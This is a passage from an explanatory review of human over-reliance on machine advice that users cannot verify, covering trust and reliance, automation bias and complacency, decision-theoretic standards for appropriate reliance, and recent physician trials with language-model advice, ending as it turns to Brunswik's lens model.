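# Over-reliance on superficial cues when users cannot verify a machine's performance: causal attribution and workload

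## Trust, reliance, and the misuse and disuse of machines

People act every day on machine output they cannot check, such as a route, a credit score, a suggested diagnosis or a paragraph of legal advice. They over-rely on a machine, or misuse it, when they rely on it more than its performance warrants. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technology, have long examined this problem in aircraft, ships and factories, and research on artificial intelligence has adopted many of their terms. People who cannot check a machine often judge it by whatever is easy to notice, such as a fluent answer, an answer that matches their own, or a result that turned out well. These are superficial cues, which may or may not be related to accuracy.

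A tenant who has moved abroad gets a letter from her landlord in a language she does not read. She photographs it with a translation app, which tells her in fluent English that the lease renews automatically and she need do nothing. The translation may be right, or the app may have dropped a "not". She can read only the app's version, and she has to decide whether to reply to the landlord.

### Trust and reliance

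Trust is the tenant's willingness to depend on the app, based on what she expects of it. Reliance is what she does, in this case putting the letter in a drawer. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They use a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

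Trust and reliance often do not match. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. A tenant may think poorly of translation apps and still rely on one because her landlord wants an answer tonight and she knows nobody who reads the language. Or she may trust the app completely and still pay for a sworn translation because a court requires one.

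In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected published correlations between people's reported trust in a machine and how much they depended on it. The average was .15, so differences in trust account for only about 2 percent of the differences in dependence. The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, and a single study of six operators produced both a −.16 and the .71, so the average is noisy and perhaps hides some real variation between situations. Reported trust was a somewhat better predictor of how closely people watched the machine. People who reported more trust tended to watch it less, with a correlation of −.31, though this figure rests on two studies with 35 and 6 participants.

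*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 17 military aviators managed four simulated flight tasks at once, each with automation that they could switch on. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their reported trust in this system predicted how they used the automation. The kind of task and the aviators' workload did predict it, and those who felt more heavily loaded more often followed a prompt to turn the automation on. A study of 17 people could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, so the null result is more convincing alongside Patton's average than on its own.

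Patton cites a proposal by the researchers Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when users, like the tenant, cannot judge how much the machine is helping them. If that is right, asking such users how much they trust a machine is a poor way to predict how they will use it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, here how well the app translates letters of this kind, whatever the tenant thinks of it. Calibration is how closely her trust or reliance matches that trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when trust falls short. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers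 and lost much of the benefit.

Calibration is how closely trust matches a machine's capability, and resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a machine that is right half the time almost as much as one that is right nine times in ten has poor resolution, even if their trust is at the right level for one of them. A user who cannot check a machine's answers is likely to have trouble with both calibration and resolution.

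Workload is the demand that all of a person's current tasks make on her limited attention and time. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies study of air traffic control, acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted, but many describe a relation between what the situation demands and what the person can supply. The same letter is therefore a greater load on a morning when the tenant is late for work and her child is ill than on a quiet Sunday.

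### How checking fails

Verification means checking an output against evidence that does not come from the machine. Asking a translation app to translate a letter a second time is not verification, and neither is asking a chatbot whether it is sure. Verification can fail in at least five ways, which need different remedies.

Some questions have no accepted right answer. A man might ask a chatbot whether he should forgive his brother, or which of two drafts of a wedding speech is more moving. He may like or dislike the answer, but he has no standard to check it against, and no amount of time or money will produce one.

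Users can check some answers only when it is too late to act on what they learn. If a retirement calculator tells a thirty-year-old woman how much to save each month, she will find out whether it was right at about the time she can no longer do anything about it. She can check a weather forecast the next morning, however, and treat the next one differently if it was wrong.

Some outcomes arrive promptly but are still weak evidence of a machine's performance, because they have many causes. If a doctor follows a program's advice on a drug and the patient recovers, the patient might have recovered without the drug, on a different one, or because a nurse noticed something. To isolate the program's contribution, the doctor would need a comparison group and many similar patients rather than just one.

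The tenant lacks the knowledge to find the right answer, which any native speaker could read off the page. Her problem is in principle the easiest of the cases to fix, because she needs help from such a person rather than a new discovery.

Finally, checking may take too long to be worthwhile. A lawyer with a machine-made summary of forty judgments could read all forty, but then the summary would have saved her no time. She is able to verify the summary and has a decent reason not to, but whether that reason is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

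Real situations mix these. Someone with a chatbot's guess about a skin rash lacks the medical knowledge to check it, may not learn for weeks whether it was right, and even then has unclear evidence because the rash changed on its own. Experimenters need to know the right answers to count mistakes, so laboratory studies of over-reliance almost always concern people who cannot or do not verify answers that the experimenter already knows. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis selected for their review scored reliance by objective measures. Such work largely excludes questions without an accepted answer, so its findings apply to them only by analogy.

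### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what goes wrong between people and automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Humans and Automation* discusses workplaces such as the cockpit and sorts how people deal with automation into four categories: use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

Use means that an operator voluntarily switches the automation on or off. Trust, mental workload and risk can all influence the choice. Misuse is over-reliance, either as a failure of monitoring, where the operator does not notice that the machine has gone wrong, or as a decision bias, where the operator gives the machine's advice too much weight. Parasuraman and Riley say that monitoring depends on the operator's workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the saliency of its state indicators, meaning how readily a person notices what the machine is currently doing. A small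 lamp that changes from green to amber, for example, has low saliency.

Disuse is neglect or underuse of a machine that would have helped. Its common cause, they argue, is the false alarm, and behind the false alarm lies a piece of arithmetic that designers often skip. Every detector trades false alarms against omissions: make it more sensitive and it will miss less and cry out more. What a given setting means for the operator depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the danger is really there. If *h* is the share of real hazards that set off the alarm, *f* the share of safe cases that set it off, and *p* the base rate, then the share of alarms that are genuine is

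*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of hazards and sounds in only 2 percent of safe cases, and one case in a thousand is hazardous. In 100,000 cases, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 hazards and 1,998 of the 99,900 safe cases. Fewer than 5 in 100 alarms are genuine, despite the detector's excellent specifications, and an operator who has heard a few dozen alarms will start to ignore them.

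Whether ignoring the alarm counts as disuse depends on how serious the hazard is and how much a response disrupts her work. She must respond to about 22 alarms to catch one hazard. If the hazard is a collision and a response takes five seconds, ignoring the alarm is disuse with terrible consequences. If the hazard is a paper jam and a response means stopping the line for ten minutes, she has probably judged well.

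Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions, or install the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever is left over. For example, a firm might replace its translators with software and have one remaining employee approve five hundred letters a day. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The employee will very likely approve nearly everything, and an observer who looks only at her will correctly call this over-reliance but miss most of the explanation, which is how the firm designed her job.

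Parasuraman and Riley warn that the factors they list interact and that individuals differ widely, which makes it hard to predict whether a given operator will use a given machine. A simulation by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s illustrates these individual differences. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for two hours a day over three days and could run each of three subsystems manually or automatically. Some leaned towards manual control and others towards automation, and they rarely switched within a session, even after the subsystem had failed.

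Parasuraman and Riley are cautious about workload. They list it as an influence both on whether people switch automation on and on how well they monitor it, and their warning about prediction applies to the first of these. Later work has done little to clarify its effects. Patton looked at three studies that compared higher with lower workload and called the trends inconclusive. Trust rose with workload in one study, stayed flat in another and fell in the third.

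### The standard behind "too much"

Judging that someone relies too much on a machine requires a standard for the right amount of reliance. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory by Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), uses a rational decision maker as the standard. Such a person relies on an automated aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Disuse is ignoring the aid in that situation, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would have served the user better.

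In the simplest case, all errors cost the same. Let *m* be the probability that the machine is right on cases of this kind and *u* the probability that the user would be right without it. She should rely on the machine if *m* is greater than *u*, and otherwise not. If errors differ in cost, she should instead compare expected losses, which are (1 − *m*) times the cost of a typical machine error and (1 − *u*) times the cost of a typical error of her own. Suppose the app gets 5 letters in 100 wrong and each mistake costs the tenant €1,000, because she confidently does the wrong thing. Her own guesses are wrong 40 times in 100 but cost only €100 each, because when she is guessing she writes back to ask. Relying on the app then costs her an average of €50 a letter and guessing costs her €40, so she would do better to ignore the app even though it is far more accurate.

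Whether a person should rely on a machine therefore depends on how its accuracy compares with that of the alternatives. Someone who would be right 30 percent of the time and has nobody else to ask should rely on a machine that is right 55 percent of the time.

### Why people depart from the standard

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that cognitive, social and motivational processes lead people to rely on machines too much or too little. They built on earlier hypotheses by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka and on research into why groups often get less done than their members could.

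Automation bias is the cognitive habit of using a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The report opens with an accident that fits this description. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá first. The crew picked the first item, as they usually did, and the aircraft began to turn towards a beacon well behind it. The aircraft hit a mountain shortly afterwards.

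In the laboratory, Dzindolet and her colleagues showed students about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, for three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each photograph, a "contrast detector" reported whether a soldier was present, and the students then gave their own answer. They knew the detector's accuracy, which was 60, 75 or 90 percent depending on their group. The students erred with a probability of .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. This pattern held at all three levels of accuracy, and the researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

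The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Anyone who gives the detector any weight will tend to make more errors when it is wrong, even if they give it exactly the weight it deserves. The gap between .27 and .13 therefore shows that the detector influenced the students, but we can't tell whether it influenced them too much without knowing how they would have done by ignoring it. It is more telling that the pattern did not change with the detector's accuracy, since a well-calibrated user should rely much more on a 90 percent detector than on a 60 percent one.

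In a second set of studies, the students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own, which removed the opportunity for automation bias. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's. Among students who had just learned that the detector had performed far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own. In a related experiment by Moes and others, 67 percent of students turned down an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Together with the first study, these results suggest that people rely on advice they receive before making up their minds but reject it when they must formally hand over the decision. Dzindolet and colleagues are right to call this evidence indirect, because the two sets of studies differ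 both in what the students had to choose and in when they received the advice.

They explained the disuse by social processes, above all relative trust. In their account, people decide whether to rely on a machine by comparing its perceived reliability with their own, so improving the machine changes nothing until users judge it more reliable than themselves. Both judgments are prone to error. People tend to overrate themselves, and they also start with a high opinion of machines. Students who had not yet seen the detector at work expected it to make about 14 errors in 200 trials, while students who expected advice from a fellow student predicted about 46.

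Relative trust cannot fully explain these choices. The students who knew that the detector had beaten them had good reason to rate it higher, yet most still chose to rely on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues examined participants' written reasons. Nearly a quarter said that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others said that a reward should in fairness depend on their own work, and they gave this reason more often when the alternative was another student's decisions (24 people, or 44 percent) than when it was the machine's (9 people, or 17 percent). The researchers also suspected that participants wanted to feel in control. Fairness and control are unrelated to accuracy, so better information about accuracy may not change these motives.

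The motivational process concerns effort. People in groups often work less hard when they feel that others will do the task, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect the same of a person paired with a machine. How hard the person works depends on whether the effort seems necessary, whether success would lead to anything, and whether the outcome is worth the trouble. The trouble increases with the number of other tasks, fatigue, boredom, and the inconvenience of switching between manual and automatic operation. Here they could cite monitoring experiments in which over-reliance appeared only among people who had other tasks to do at the same time. Large rewards and heavy penalties make people try harder, and Dzindolet and colleagues even suggest that misuse might not occur in combat, citing interviews with Gulf War soldiers who said they had switched their automated systems off. This is conjecture,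 as they more or less acknowledge, because their own experiments paid for correct answers but never varied the amount.

### When the user cannot apply the standard

All three parts of this framework assume a person who could do the job herself. The students could look for the soldier themselves, and look harder when motivated, but the tenant cannot read the letter however hard she tries. Higher stakes may lead her to find a translator, but they do not improve her own reading, so motivation can affect her only by prompting her to verify the app's output. Relative trust also works differently for her because she has almost no trust in her own ability. Nearly any app will seem better than her own reading, so she needs to compare it with whatever other help she could get.

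A deeper difficulty is that the standard compares the machine's real ability with the user's, and Dzindolet and colleagues remark in passing that "the 'actual' ability is never known". The user has only perceived ability, which mixes real ability with error. In the soldier experiments, the researchers could shrink the error because they knew where the soldiers were and could tell the students how often each party had been wrong. The tenant gets no such feedback. She has used the app for forty letters but does not know how many it got right, so she cannot estimate *m* from its record. Her impression of the app must have come from its smooth English, its brand, or the fact that no landlord has yet complained.

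Someone else who knows the app's record can still tell whether the user over-relies on it. The term describes how her reliance compares with the app's performance. It does not imply that she was careless or could have known better, though much of the writing on misuse makes that inference.

### A bad outcome and a bad decision to rely

Suppose the app is right 95 times in 100, an error does the same harm whoever makes it, and this letter is one of the five the app gets wrong. The tenant loses her flat, even though her decision to rely on the app was sound by the standard above. If she had instead used a worthless app that happened to get this letter right, her decision would have been bad despite the good result. Over many letters, good decisions produce better results, but a single result is weak evidence about the decision that led to it.

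Much current research defines over-reliance case by case. In Raees and Papangelis's formulation, which is the usual one, a person over-relies when she accepts incorrect advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice. On this view, a user who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system is merely complying, so she does not rely on it appropriately, however well she does. By Dzindolet and colleagues' standard, she does rely on it appropriately if she would do worse alone and cannot tell the system's good answers from its bad ones. The case-by-case definition is convenient for an experimenter with an answer key, but a user who cannot verify the answers has no way to meet it. It is fairer to judge her by whether she chose the better policy between following the system and working alone.

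*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on AI explanations, uses a thought experiment to show another weakness of grading reliance by outcomes. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 possible classes with the help of an AI, and both can tell perfectly when the AI is correct. Both therefore accept its correct answers and reject its incorrect ones, so their reliance scores are close to perfect. Yet Avery's expected accuracy is 82 percent and Blake's is 55 percent. The difference must come from the answers they choose after rejecting the AI's, which the reliance score misses because replacing one wrong answer with another still counts as appropriate reliance. The paper recommends grading the strategy instead of the outcome, or dropping the phrase "appropriate reliance" and looking at how well the person and machine perform together.

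Another way to keep luck out of judging a person's reliance is to compare their performance with what a perfectly rational person would have earned on the same task with the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this benchmark. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and it splits the shortfall from the benchmark into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing to distinguish between the available signals.

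The tenant can have either problem. Suppose seventy of her next hundred letters are typed and thirty are handwritten. The app is nearly always right on typed letters and often wrong on handwritten ones, which a neighbour will read if she asks. She does best to follow the app only on the typed letters. If she follows it on all hundred, she relies on it too often. If she follows it on seventy but picks them by how natural the English sounds, she relies on it at the right rate but on many of the wrong letters. Fluent English can therefore do harm by raising her overall reliance or by misdirecting it without changing the rate. A researcher who measured only how often she followed the app would notice only the first problem.

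## Automation bias and complacency

A market gardener heats her greenhouse with an automatic controller that runs the boiler, sounds an alarm when its sensors register a dangerous temperature, and sometimes displays instructions such as "open the vents". A glass thermometer hangs by the door, but by January she has stopped looking at it. One night the boiler fails, no alarm sounds, and she loses her seedlings. In February the controller displays "open the vents", and she opens them even though the thermometer she has just walked past reads three degrees.

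She was complacent in January, when she monitored the machine too little to notice that it had failed, and she showed automation bias in February, when she took the machine's advice instead of checking for herself. Both lead to misuse, but complacency concerns supervising a process that a machine runs, while automation bias concerns a decision that the person still has to make with a machine's advice.

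Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, either without checking other available evidence or despite that evidence. The gardener made an omission error in January and a commission error in February. Omission errors do not always involve complacency, however. If she had read the thermometer in January but decided that the heating must be fine because no alarm had sounded, she would still have made an omission error, but not out of complacency, since she had checked.

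### The founding experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a low or a high level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

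After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than participants with variable reliability. When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were visible and people had the skill to spot them. The constant condition included a machine that was consistently poor. Steady performance, good or bad, seems to have made people less watchful than changing performance did, perhaps because each bad spell in the variable condition reminded them to look.

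This experiment does not show whether people would have missed the same problems without a machine. Skitka describes a direct test in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on research she did with Kathleen Mosier. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave directions for responding. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

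Of the 100 waypoint and gauge events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, even though these contradicted gauges and a map that they knew to be accurate. Only one of them followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

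Yet the aided students averaged more correct responses overall. Subtracting from Skitka's totals gives the unaided students' score on the six events where the aid gave wrong directions.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events for which the aid gave a wrong direction | 2.08 | about 6 |
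| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about eleven events to its users' scores and took away about six, so following it was better than working without it. But the students could also have treated each announcement as a prompt to glance at the gauge, and kept an eye on the gauges in between. A student who checked the gauges as well as the unaided group did on the twelve awkward events would have scored about 95.

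High trust does not explain why they failed to do this. The aid was right 94 percent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving directions, but its users estimated both figures at about 81 or 82 percent. They underrated the aid but still over-relied on it in the twelve events that mattered. If Skitka had asked them only how reliable they thought the aid was, she would have predicted too little reliance.

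The participants were undergraduates who earned course credit and had only a score at stake, so there is reason to doubt that their error rates apply to an airline cockpit. However, experienced people make these errors too.

### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias, which most researchers had treated separately. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

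They explain both phenomena by attention. A person has limited attention and tends to direct it where it makes a difference. Watching a machine that usually works rarely makes a difference, so she watches something else. If she is supervising a process, she looks less often and misses failures. If she is taking advice, she may not look up the other evidence, or she may look at it without taking it in, as the gardener did when she walked past the thermometer. On this account, a person can make a commission error without believing that the machine is more accurate than the gauge, because she may never have considered the gauge. This fits Skitka's students, who would all have said that the gauges were more accurate.

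Others doubt that one mechanism covers all the cases. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) reviewed the automation bias literature alongside their own case study of computer support in health care, and they object to the term "over-reliance". It suggests that the user relied on the machine too much and should be told to rely on it less. The term therefore favours remedies such as training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes.

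Some mammography software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes research in which wrong marks made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided. These readers may have trusted the software and stopped searching. But a mark in one part of the image may also have drawn their eyes away from a tumour elsewhere, or a faint shadow that they would normally have called suspicious may have looked harmless beside the marked areas. A reader who distrusts the software is still exposed to the last two effects, so telling her to rely on it less would do little about them. Showing the marks only after she has finished her own search might do more.

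### When little monitoring is sensible

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent, because "complacency" implies that she should have looked more often. Looking takes time and attention, and it seldom finds a fault in a reliable machine, so even an operator who looks as often as she should will miss some failures. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than the best possible strategy required.

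A simple model makes the objection concrete. Suppose the gardener looks at the thermometer every *T* hours and each look costs her *c* in lost work. The boiler fails *r* times an hour on average, and a failure does damage worth *d* for every hour that she does not notice it. A failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so her expected cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *rdT*/2,

which is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rd*). If a look costs €1, the boiler fails once in 100 hours and an unnoticed failure costs €200 an hour, she should look once an hour. She will then discover a failure half an hour late on average, and sometimes almost an hour late, without having done anything wrong. If she buys a boiler that fails a quarter as often, the best interval doubles to two hours, and so does the average delay. An investigator who saw only the delays would say that the better boiler had made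 her complacent.

The objection is logically correct, and it weakens any study that infers complacency from missed failures alone, but it does not excuse every missed failure. The crew of the Royal Majesty did not notice an error in the ship's position until it ran aground. A navigator can check the position against a second source in a few minutes, and a grounding costs millions, so checking often enough to catch the error was worthwhile under any plausible estimates.

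Skitka's experiment also provides a partial reply, because it allows an estimate of how much watching the gauges interfered with tracking. The unaided students had to watch the gauges constantly, and they caught nearly all of the critical events. If this had taken much attention away from the joystick, they should have tracked worse than the aided students, but Skitka found no significant difference. The aided students could apparently have watched the gauges as closely without tracking much worse.

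Parasuraman and colleagues have a weaker reply. Their participants did have other work that suffered when they looked away from it, and nobody calculated how often they should have checked the automation. Still, a person supervising a consistently unreliable routine has a strong reason to keep checking it, and the constant condition, in which detection was poor, included such a routine. How closely people monitor a machine should depend on how often it fails, and it is hard to see why they should monitor it less merely because its failure rate is steady.

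### Wrong advice from language models

The early experiments used gauges and alarms. Language models give advice in prose, often with reasons, and recent trials have tested whether professionals handle wrong advice of this kind any better.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional diagnostic resources. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Reviewers scored the physicians'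 diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed recommendations also ranked the correct diagnosis first less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the 14-point difference came entirely from the three flawed cases, averaging about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted the ChatGPT recommendations.

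The researchers conclude that the errors induced automation bias. That is likely, but the trial can't show how much of the 14-point difference was due to this bias, because it had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT. Wrong advice may have misled some physicians, while others may simply have lacked the good advice that raised the control group's scores. A physician who spotted every planted error and relied on her own judgement could still have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right answer.

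In the follow-up trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases. All were offered ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers had derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result suggests that physicians can reject more bad advice than they usually do if something tells them which cases to check again, and that they may have lacked this information rather than the willingness to check.

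In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had physicians answer each question alone first, which avoided the problem of the missing baseline. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. After each answer, they saw the response from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them, and judged whether each passage supported CORA's response. They could then keep or change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's responses.

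Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they received CORA's advice, although some of the gain could have come from simply thinking again. Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3 percent) where they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 (64.6 percent) where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Both rates would have been 100 percent if the physicians had judged the advice perfectly.

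Chanda and colleagues say that the physicians used the advice selectively and did not show automation bias, which they would expect to appear as near-total acceptance of good advice and almost no resistance to bad. Skitka's experiment, one of the standard demonstrations of automation bias, would not clearly pass this demanding test either, because her students avoided about a third of the aid's wrong directions. It seems better to say that the physicians were selective but still gave up a correct answer about one time in three when the machine disagreed with it.

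The citations affected when physicians gave up a correct answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no cited passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't randomly assigned. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already drawn to the wrong answer may have read more support into them. Unlike participants in the early experiments, who neglected to look at the evidence, these physicians read the evidence in front of them, but CORA had chosen it.

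### How often it happens

The recent trials, like the older experiments, found that wrong advice from a machine makes capable people perform worse, but the findings are much less consistent on how often this happens.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent), wrong advice led them to overturn a correct judgement about whether the proportion exceeded 25 percent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified aircraft and then saw an AI recommendation. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9 percent. In both groups, disuse (rejecting correct advice) was more common than accepting incorrect advice.

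Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. The physicians using CORA gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one in 17 decisions. That is 35 percent of the 48 decisions in which they could have made this mistake, but only 2.3 percent of all 736. The 7 percent in the pathology experiment is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so it understates how often experts abandoned a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Of the 67 changes these experts made to agree with the AI, 38 were for the worse.

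Design matters too. In all three of these studies, people committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. By contrast, Skitka's aid gave its advice as the event occurred, and the Pakistani physicians could read ChatGPT's recommendation before they had formed a view. Dzindolet and colleagues had suspected that people resist advice more once they have made up their minds. The newer results fit that suspicion, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

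*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited crowd workers online for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and where studies of this kind did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey attributes much of the published effect to participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so accepting the machine's answer may have been a reasonable choice for them.

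Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that looked for traces of the chatbot in physicians' notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes from consultations where the chatbot was used from notes where it wasn't, which is evidence against wholesale copying. However, the trial did not give anyone wrong advice, so it can't show how the physicians would have responded to such advice.

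The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that automation bias persists with AI tools and that its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. A single rate for automation bias would mean little without knowing the advice's accuracy, the order in which people saw it, and what they could check it against.

### Users who have nothing to check against

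Almost everyone in the early experiments could have checked the machine, because the gauges were on the screen and the students knew how to read them. The tenant with the letter in a foreign language cannot check her translation, so several of the terms in this section do not quite apply to her. She cannot neglect evidence she does not have, so following a wrong translation is a commission error only in the sense that the advice was wrong and she acted on it. If the app leaves out a sentence about the notice period, she makes an omission error that vigilance could not have prevented. In the model of the gardener's thermometer, checking is so difficult for her that the best strategy is not to check at all.

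The attentional explanation therefore carries over poorly, as do the remedies based on it. A quiet room, fewer tasks and a reminder to be careful might have helped Skitka's students, but not the tenant. The error rates don't carry over either. The students followed wrong directions 65 percent of the time while ignoring a gauge, so that rate can't be used to estimate how often people without a gauge would follow them.

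People act on wrong advice from machines even when they know the machine can be wrong, and this finding does carry over to users who cannot check the advice. Skitka had told her students that the machine could be wrong, and the Pakistani physicians had had 20 hours of training. Users who cannot check have only the general knowledge that the machine is fallible, which is not enough to identify the wrong answers.

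*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites some evidence that users defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate. An experiment by Dratsch and others, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, is consistent with this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

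Novices were almost as accurate as veterans when the suggestion was correct, and the difference in skill showed only when it was wrong. Part of the novices' drop in accuracy is not evidence of bias, because they would have misread more of these mammograms on their own anyway. Someone who is often wrong alone also has good reason to follow a system that has been right ten times out of ten. This reasoning applies even more strongly to the tenant, who cannot read the letter at all.

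It is also unclear whether the tenant's deference has much to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also summarizes an experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy significantly under either label. The tenant might also have put the letter in the drawer if she had asked a confident neighbour who knew the language poorly.

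## Superficial cues and what they say about accuracy

The tenant cannot observe how well the app or the neighbour translates, so she infers it from the app's fluent English and the neighbour's confident manner. The reliability of these cues depends on how often fluent or confident translations are correct, and she has no way to find that out.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgements of this kind with his lens model, in which people judge a property they cannot observe directly through cues, observable signs that correlate with the property more or less closely. A woman who meets a talkative man in colourful clothes may conclude that he is extraverted. Her accuracy depends on how closely talkativeness and colourful clothing correlate with extraversion, and on how much weight she gives each.

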